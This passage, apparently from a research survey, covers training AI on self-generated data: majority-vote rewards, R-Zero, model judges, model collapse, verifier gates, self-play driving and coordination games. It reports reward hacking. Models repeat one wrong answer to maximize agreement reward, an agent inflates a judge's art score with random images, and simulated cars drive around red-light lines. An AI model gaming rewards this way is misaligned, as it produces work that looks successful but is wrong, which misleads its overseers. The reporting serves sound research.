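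Some of this improvement may have little to do with the vote. Shao and colleagues raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points by assigning rewards at random, while Zuo and colleagues raised it by 36.7 points with majority votes under somewhat different test conditions. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%, which is better evidence that the vote helps, since random rewards rarely help Llama models.

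#### Why wrong labels do not stop the gains at once

At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This can happen when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the true answer is 7, and ten attempts give 3 three times, 7 twice, and five other numbers once each. The most common answer, 3, becomes the label. The three attempts that answered 3 get a reward of 1 and the two that answered 7 get 0, and these five rewards are wrong. The other five attempts correctly get 0, so half the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

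Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard questions. The 92% makes this explanation look stronger than it is. In the example, GRPO gives each 3 an advantage of 1.53 and every other answer −0.65, including the two correct ones. On a question like this, training makes only a wrong answer more likely, even though most of the rewards are accurate.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If learning on one question never affected another, the final accuracy would equal that of the original model's majority vote. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above that level. What it learned from questions where the majority answer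 was right must have carried over to questions where the majority answer was originally wrong.

This depends on the model's prior knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

#### Collapse to a single answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same reward on larger sets of human-written mathematics problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a copy trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training on the true answers achieved, before its accuracy collapsed.

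The reward kept rising as the accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy maximizes a majority-vote reward, since identical answers always match the majority. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar should be added to some water, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a physics problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward because every other attempt also ended in 0.

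Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The simplest is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of questions with known answers, and 1% of the problems was enough for this set. The other two methods need no answer key. Taking the majority votes from the original model and never updating them made training stable and worked about as well. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy.

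Other researchers have tried to improve the vote itself. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but its reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a wrong majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal framework for determining when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

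#### R-Zero: votes on questions the system wrote itself

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines majority votes with a proposer that writes the questions. The proposer and solver start as two copies of one pretrained model and train in turn. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set if between three and seven of the answers agree, and the most common answer becomes its label.

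The proposer's reward has the same form as the difficulty reward, 1 − |2p − 1|, but p is now the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, whether or not that answer is correct. Both hard questions and nonsensical ones can split the solver's answers evenly.

Three rounds of training raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven mathematics tests by 6.5 points. Huang and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, check samples of the labels, and found that the labels got worse throughout.

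| Round | Solver's mathematics score | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The two judges' figures differ by up to 14 points, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both show a steep fall. One reason is that the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

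Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed part of it. Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, because a smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model also loses diversity by training only on its own output. This fits Dineen and colleagues' finding that R-Zero's proposer soon relies on a few templates.

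As in R-Zero, label accuracy fell in *AERO* (2026), another system that writes harder questions each round. By the fifth round, its majority votes were only 35% accurate. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy rose from round to round in a method that also uses a small set of human-labelled problems. Combining self-play with human data also helped R-Zero. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when trained on human-labelled problems after self-play than when trained on those problems alone. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts a few human examples in the proposer's prompt to keep its questions grounded.

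Huang and colleagues state that R-Zero needs tasks with objectively correct answers. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it does not work directly for essays, where no two attempts will match.

### A model as judge

For tasks like writing an essay, a language model can score the output. In a *self-rewarding* system, one model both writes several replies to an instruction and scores them. It is then trained to make replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

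Training a model on its own judgments can work if judging is easier than writing, a difference called the *generation–verification gap*. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking them takes one multiplication. For an essay or a research plan, the gap may be small, and a model that fails to detect a flaw when writing may also fail to detect it when judging.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, treat a model's abilities as its performance in a competitive game against itself. They report that self-play alone improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding. But no rules determine which of two friendly emails is better, as they determine who wins at Go. If a model judges the emails, training will also reward whatever that model wrongly prefers.

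Zhou and colleagues found that the official judge of their video-game benchmark, a version of GPT-5.5 that looks at the running game, gives higher art scores to ready-made images than to plain coloured shapes. An agent raised the art score to 1.8 times its original value by replacing the shapes with images, without changing the game's code. Better pictures do improve a game's art, but even randomly chosen images raised the score. The judge also scored the same picture very consistently each time, so consistency is poor evidence that a score measures what it should.

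Judges can be safer when they supplement a sound verifier. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, for example, a mistaken score from the guide couldn't make a false proof count as correct.

### No filter at all

Without a filter, each model learns from whatever the previous one wrote. Small errors accumulate from one generation to the next, and rare material disappears. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this *model collapse*.

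Training on generated samples can lose rare material. A word that appears once per million words has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a million words. If it is missing and the next model trains only on that sample, that model won't produce the word, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

Errors build up in a similar way. Suppose the first model estimates the average height of a population from n measurements, each with variance σ². Its estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. It then generates n heights around that estimate for the next model to learn from, and so on. Each generation adds new sampling error, so after t generations the error variance is about

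tσ²/n

This grows without limit. Now suppose that every generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original measurements, and adds n new heights. The new heights make up half of the second model's data, a third of the third model's, and so on. Their error counts for less each time, and the total is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After ten generations, the error variance is 10σ²/n if each model replaces the old data and 1.55σ²/n if it keeps them.

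In *Is model collapse inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) propose accumulating real and synthetic data in this way. The other main remedy is to filter the generated data with a verifier, which Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Beyond model collapse*. As a small example, self-training in Zhang's experiment with grade-school problems made the model worse without a filter and better with one.

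Careless training on generated text can therefore cause model collapse, but that isn't a reason to avoid self-generated data in general. Shafayat and colleagues also note that it is unclear how far these results apply to reinforcement learning, where a model doesn't simply copy its earlier outputs.

### Filtering the tasks instead of the answers

A system that writes its own problems can use a verifier to check the answers or to check whether a problem is fit to train on. *Survive or Collapse*, from May 2026, tests which check matters more.

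The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what short Python programs print. The model also proposed the programs. With the data gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same output both times it was run. With the gate off, any response in the right format could enter.

The experiments also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched Python's actual output or on the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with one another. The proposer's reward rose as the solver's success rate fell, and success was judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

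The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators and two integer variables to test whether the results were specific to Python. The table shows the accuracy after training.

| Gate | Reference for proposer's reward | Basis of solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
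| On | Actual output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Actual output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every combination of rewards worked with the gate on, even when neither reward used Python's output, but all of them failed on Python when the gate was off.

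#### Two ways to fail

A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts fails because it gets a higher reward for repeating one wrong answer than for being right most of the time. Suppose 10 of the 16 attempts give the right answer and the other six are all different. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 10/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, for an average of 0.41. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each gets 1. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, so it can't correct the mistake. Without the gate, the solver reached almost perfect agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps.

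Rewarding a solver for matching Python's actual output also fails when a program has no single right output. A program that prints an unordered set of words, for instance, may print them in a different order each time it runs. Without a filter to reject such programs, they fill the training pool, and comparing the solver's answer with Python's output no longer shows whether the answer is correct.

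Every valid expression in the toy language gives exactly one whole number, so solvers rewarded for matching the actual output stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. The researchers conclude that the language itself partly replaces the gate.

Surprisingly, when the solver's reward was agreement and the gate was off, training on Python collapsed faster with a proposer that used the actual output than with one that used its own claims. The researchers attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. Results in the toy language give this little support, since the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18.

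#### How strict the gate must be

The researchers also let a fraction of the invalid programs through. At 5%, the solver's agreement began to diverge from its accuracy on the training tasks, but its accuracy on test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. An average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting level at 40%, so anyone who looked only at that average could have missed the collapse.

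Delaying the leak didn't help. When a 5% leak was introduced after 150 steps with a strict gate, accuracy was 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 when the gate stayed strict. Accuracy was also lower than in the run with a 5% leak from the start, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

Late in training, however, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs to the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the old tasks.

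#### Whether a gate is enough

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, but experiments by Shafayat and colleagues make this doubtful as a general rule. They used human-written problems with definite answers, which would have passed almost any gate, and training on agreement still collapsed. The results may differ because *Survive or Collapse* used a penalty ten times larger for drifting from the original model, or because the types of task were different. The evidence that a gate is necessary is stronger, at least for Python.

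The gate is also a fixed verifier. It does not give the solver the right answer, but it relies on a Python interpreter to run each program twice and establish that there is one. The training runs with agreement rewards therefore still used the interpreter in the data pipeline, though not in the reward. A question like "Which of these two policies is fairer?" has no program to run, so the gate cannot be applied to it.

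### Practising for a problem that nobody can check

*Test-Time Self-Play: Scaling without a Verifier* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that has to solve one hard programming problem without tests for it. The model writes easier, related problems and practises on those, where its answers can be checked.

In one case, the target problem gives a list of numbers and a number K. For each number in the list, the program must choose K numbers that include it and have the largest possible common divisor. The proposer breaks this down into exercises such as finding the largest whole number that divides at least K entries. One round works as follows:

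1. The proposer reads the target problem, along with some earlier exercises and how often the solver succeeded on them. It then drafts a new exercise and a program that solves it.
2. The model writes a clean statement and test inputs from that program, so that the exercise matches what the program really does.
3. Python runs the program to get the expected outputs. A filter rejects programs that crash, take too long or always print the same thing.
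4. The solver attempts the exercise eight times and earns a reward for each attempt that passes all the tests.
5. The proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds half the time.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 28 problems that it solved between 0.2% and 69% of the time. Practice raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problem. Most of the gain came within ten steps, though a full run of 50 steps takes 19,200 attempts at exercises for each target problem.

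Majority voting did slightly better than practice when the correct solution was already the model's most common one, which was true of only 10 of the 28 problems. Voting did much worse when the correct solution ranked second and failed when it ranked third or lower, though practice still helped in some of those cases. Practice brought almost no gain on the nine problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, where drawing many samples from the original model and using a strong verifier worked slightly better.

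The subtitle describes the target problem accurately, but the method needs Python for every exercise. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest extending the method to other fields by using tools such as simulators or databases. In a field without such a tool, the model could write easier exercises but would have no independent way to grade them.

### Judging research proposals

Research judgement is such a field, because no program can run two research proposals and report which is better.

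The closest thing to an answer key is an expert's choice, and experts make mistakes. Suppose two experts each independently pick the better of two proposals 80% of the time. They will agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a reward based on one expert's choices will be wrong for one pair in five.

A model could also judge the same pair of proposals many times and be rewarded for agreeing with its majority verdict, but this training would only strengthen the preference it already had. If it chose the worse proposal in 60% of its attempts, the reward would push that share towards 100%.

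## The physical world and other people: when the simulator is wrong or missing

Driving is easier to score than a research proposal because a simulator can detect a crash. A Go program practises exactly the game it will play, but a driving policy trained in a simulator must eventually drive on real roads, which the simulator only approximates. The simulator also has to include other drivers, whose habits no set of rules fully describes.

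### Errors in the simulator

A policy that does well in simulation often does worse in the real world, a difference researchers call the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Small errors in a simulator can cause large failures because reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of an error. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers for the Estonian city of Tartu in a simulator that at first put no limit on tyre grip. The cars learned to take sharp curves at speeds impossible on a real road.

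The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which changes the simulator's settings at random from one practice run to the next. Let J(π, ξ) be the reward that policy π earns in a simulator with settings ξ. Instead of maximising J for one choice of ξ, training maximises the average

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

Tyre grip is a simple example. The highest speed at which a car can follow a curve of radius r is √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². On a 20-metre curve with μ = 1, this is 14.0 m/s, or about 50 km/h. A policy that has practised only with μ = 1 may learn to drive at that speed, and it will slide wide on a road with μ = 0.7, where the limit is 42 km/h. Sisask and colleagues drew μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and hid the value from the policy. If crashes are penalised heavily enough, the best strategy for a policy trained this way is to stay near 42 km/h, which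 is slower than necessary on most of the roads.

The researchers also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without these factors, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, because they steered too much or too little. This is good evidence that randomization helps a policy move between simulators, though a real road is a harder test. Randomization protects only against errors that someone thought to include. Friction values between 0.7 and 1.3, for example, don't cover ice, which has a friction of about 0.1.

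### GIGAFLOW

The largest published experiment in self-play driving comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which one policy, trained without any human driving data, controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The researchers estimate a cost of under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the full run.

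They then tested it on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two use scenes from recorded traffic. The same policy beat the best previous system on each, although each of those systems had been trained or designed for its benchmark. In 44,097 Waymax scenes it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into it or because the scene began with two road users overlapping.

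In a longer test, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are hard to compare because all the traffic in the test consisted of copies of the same policy, all set to drive cautiously. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation and make no claim about real roads.

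People supplied much more than they did for Go. The road network came from eight existing synthetic maps, which the program stretched and reflected to make 128 variants. The reward has nine terms, for goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and time. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for many of these terms, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. The researchers also made some drivers unreliable, with up to 5% occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% likely to brake for no reason, so that the policy would learn not to rely on other drivers.

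Some of the choices compensate for quirks of RL. For example, red lights last at most ten seconds, because RL gives less weight to later rewards and a long wait could teach a car to run the light. The researchers also watched many recorded crashes and found bugs, including gaps in the maps, some under a millimetre wide, that the simulator counted as the edge of the road.

#### An attempt to repeat it

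Sisask and colleagues used the same general approach with different software and a real map of Tartu. Their better policy had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and received much less training.

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| CARLA Leaderboard driving score | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA Longest6 driving score | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax collision rate | 0.43% | 2.20% |

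The difference in scale may explain much of the gap, but some of the failures came from the reward. The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters a junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses the line on red. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights even though its reward seems to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

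*TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps. The Tartu result suggests that a real map is not enough to make a good driver, though too many other things differed to isolate the map's effect.

Real cars also have to work out where everything is. GIGAFLOW's policy receives a list of nearby vehicles with their positions, sizes and speeds, and according to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors can supply information in this form. Realistic camera images would slow the simulator too much for self-play at this scale, so *Pictura* recommends drawing only the boxes and lanes from the driver's viewpoint, without realistic detail. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images, but it replaces RL with a method based on DAgger, in which a student policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the student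 reaches. This method needs fewer simulated steps, which matters because producing an image at every step is slow.

### Measurements that nobody has made

For many scientific questions, there is no adequate simulator. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did train partly on its own output, but only after it had learned from laboratory results. Jumper, Evans and colleagues describe the procedure in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021):

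1. They trained a first network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and by then held about 170,000 structures.
2. This network predicted structures for about 350,000 proteins whose sequences were known but whose shapes were not.
3. A filter kept the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. They trained a new network from scratch, taking about three quarters of its examples from the predictions and one quarter from the archive.

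This is called *self-distillation*, and it improved accuracy considerably. The second network had to reproduce the predictions from cropped and thinned-out inputs, so it couldn't simply copy what the first had done. The 350,000 sequences were also real data, which other laboratories had obtained by reading the genes of living things. The method therefore got more out of two sets of measurements, but it still needed both.

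There is a general reason why self-generated data can't replace a measurement. Let θ be an unknown fact about the world, D all the data that people have collected, and Y anything that a system generates from D with the help of random numbers. Y depends on θ only through D, so

P(θ | D, Y) = P(θ | D)

Suppose a new alloy melts at either 900 or 950 degrees, and existing data make the two equally likely. One real experiment would settle the question, but if a model writes a million imaginary experiments, half with each result, the odds will still be even.

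Computation is still useful, because the equation describes an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from D, and no real system has done that. The rules of Go imply the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero could learn an enormous amount without any new facts. Some questions in physics and chemistry are similar, because the known laws imply the answer and the obstacle is the amount of calculation needed to find it. But if the answer depends on something the existing data don't determine, such as how a particular patient's liver will react to a drug, someone has to collect new data.

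### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after an action, so it can serve as a simulator when nobody can write one by hand. MuZero's learned model was an early example, but MuZero kept playing real games, which exposed the model's mistakes. A policy that trains entirely inside a learned model gets no such correction.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried this with the video game Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model without playing the actual game. It was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data, though it succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model needed the players'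 recorded actions for only about 100 of the hours, and could learn most of the rest from video alone.

Robotics has a similar division. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) learned from over a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The researchers then used the model to plan movements for arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, and the arms could pick up and place objects. Recordings that connect an action to its result are scarcer than video.

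Long tasks are difficult for a learned model because its errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it will get through 1,000 steps without one only 37% of the time. A low average error can also hide large errors in particular situations. Training pushes a policy toward situations with high predicted reward, and some of these will be ones where the model has little data and overestimates the reward. The remedy is to run the policy in the real environment and record what happens, so measurements are needed again.

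### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory lets a program make those measurements. The program proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the program uses that result to choose the next experiment, in a loop much like the ones for mathematics and code.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to such a laboratory to make a protein more cheaply with the contents of broken-open cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols. The researchers tested only one protein, so the best mixture may not suit other proteins. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made roughly 150 times as many attempts at its problems during training.

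In a laboratory, the instruments and the software that interprets their readings serve as the verifier, and they can be wrong. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It identified them by automated analysis of X-ray patterns. Other chemists re-examined the patterns and argued that the analysis was unreliable and that none of the materials was new. A system trained on such labels would learn to make samples that the software misidentifies. A laboratory therefore needs reference samples and occasional checks by an independent method.

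### Why an equilibrium is safe against an opponent

Other people are hard to simulate for a different reason. Even if the simulator's physics are perfect, self-play may teach a policy to work well only with copies of itself.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. Let u(a, b) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy a against an opponent who uses b. Suppose that the game treats both players alike, and that both using σ is an equilibrium. Then u(σ, σ) = 0, and no other strategy τ does better against σ:

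u(τ, σ) ≤ u(σ, σ) = 0

In a zero-sum game, u(σ, τ) = −u(τ, σ), which gives

u(σ, τ) ≥ 0

A player who uses σ will therefore at least break even on average against any opponent, including one whose style never came up in training. Any equilibrium the program finds will do, because each is safe against all the others. The attacks on KataGo worked because its training had not reached an equilibrium.

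In a cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff, so u(σ, τ) = u(τ, σ). The first inequality still holds, but now it means that

u(σ, τ) ≤ u(σ, σ)

Changing partners cannot improve the score, and the equilibrium does not limit how much worse it can get.

### Two drivers and two conventions

Suppose that two cars meet on a narrow road and each must move to its left or its right. Both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and pass safely, and 0 otherwise. If a policy moves right with probability p and plays against its own copy, the expected reward is

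p² + (1 − p)²

The slope is 4p − 2, which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, so training amplifies any small bias in the starting network. A network that starts at 0.51 ends up always moving right, and one that starts at 0.49 ends up always moving left. Each scores a perfect 1 with its own copy, but the two crash every time they meet. Before training, both moved almost at random and would have passed each other safely about half the time.

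More practice can't fix this, because each policy is already perfect by the only measure used to train it, and the rules of the game don't favour either side of the road. A car that will drive in Britain has to learn from outside the game that people there keep left.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured this failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Good players follow conventions that make a hint carry more information than its literal meaning.

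Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored almost 24 points when playing with copies of themselves. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, a test known as *cross-play*, their average score fell to 2.52. In one pair, an agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The researchers' remedy, Other-Play, makes such codes useless during training. In each game, it randomly relabels the colours for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. An agent can no longer earn points by giving blue a secret meaning of its own. Formally, ordinary self-play maximises J(π, π), the score of a policy with its copy. Other-Play maximises the average

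E_φ[J(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

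| Training method | Score with own copy | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards could be played or discarded. It improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, probably because it led agents to rely on what a hint literally reveals about the cards.

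Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. The earlier agent had scored about 21 in cross-play with similar networks, so scoring well with other programs doesn't guarantee scoring well with people. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 17.36 in cross-play and only 12.18 with a program that imitates human players. The paper's own method, which avoids conventions almost entirely, raised those scores to 20.41 and 13.10, but lowered the score by more than three points when agents played with their own copies.

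Other-Play also needs a lever that stands out. In the game with two cars, left and right are mirror images. If training randomly swaps them for one driver, every policy scores 0.5, so the method cannot choose between policies.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, all writing their moves at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

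Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version, where the zero-sum guarantee applies, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. The researchers then trained it for the seven-player game and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. A player as good as the other six would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

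| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Similar agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Similar agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA is not a weak player, since SearchBot did terribly among six copies of it. But every outsider did badly among copies of DORA, even another DORA with a different random start. The two runs had apparently settled on different conventions, like the two cars. Starting from human games more than tripled the agent's score among human-like players, and the best results came from stopping training early, before the agent drifted too far from human play.

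The same group then made human play a permanent part of the training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. During planning, their agent Diplodocus maximises its expected score minus a penalty for departing from τ. After enough planning steps, the probability of a move a is proportional to

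τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the value of the move and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A nine times as often as move B. If both are equally good, the agent follows human habit and also picks A nine times as often. If B is worth 1 more and λ is 0.5, B's weight grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the agent still picks A 55% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it picks B almost always.

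Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

Later in 2022, Meta's CICERO played the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. It combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on messages from tens of thousands of human games. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Self-play alone could hardly have produced such an agent because, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, agents that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

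The guarantee doesn't hold outside two-player zero-sum games, but self-play can still work there. A self-trained program has beaten professionals at six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

Human data can also be useful in a game that has the guarantee. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games and was penalized for straying from human play. Two-player StarCraft is zero-sum, so AlphaStar had no partners whose conventions it needed to match. The recordings helped it explore, because a player has so many possible actions that random play will almost never build a working army, let alone discover a good strategy. OpenAI's Dota 2 program handled a similar problem with rewards that experts designed for intermediate steps.

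### A small amount of human driving

Driving is partly a coordination game, and self-play drivers also develop their own conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 situations in which a car on a side road would reach a junction at the same time as a car on the main road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the yield lines on the side road, the behaviour changed in only one case. The cars' way of taking turns worked among themselves but had little to do with the traffic code, so a human driver who relied on having priority could be in danger.

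In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues asked how much human driving data it takes to correct this. They trained a policy to imitate a small sample of recordings, then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy, much as in Diplodocus. The rest of the reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. They tested the resulting policy by having it control one car among vehicles that repeated the recorded movements of human drivers.

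| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Half an hour of recorded human driving cut the collision rate by two thirds, and 60 times as much did not lower it further. The remaining collisions were also milder, and the share of them with a change of speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% in ordinary self-play to 2.0% in the regularised version. The cars had learned to rush in ordinary self-play because RL favours earlier rewards, and the human recordings taught them to keep their distance and wait.

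The "30 minutes" doesn't cover all of the human contribution, because every practice scene took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The policy also left the road more often than ordinary self-play did, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. And the recorded cars can't react, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the policy, or how it would deal with their responses. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a few human examples can determine which convention a policy learns while self-play supplies nearly all the practice. *SPACeR* (2025) uses more human data to address the same problem. It rewards drivers for resembling a large model of human traffic, which was trained on 500,000 recorded scenes, according to Cornelisse and colleagues.

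### Negotiation and conversation

Language models start with many human conventions because pretraining has taught them how people write. Self-play may therefore improve them at cooperative tasks without the collapse seen in DORA and the Hanabi agents.

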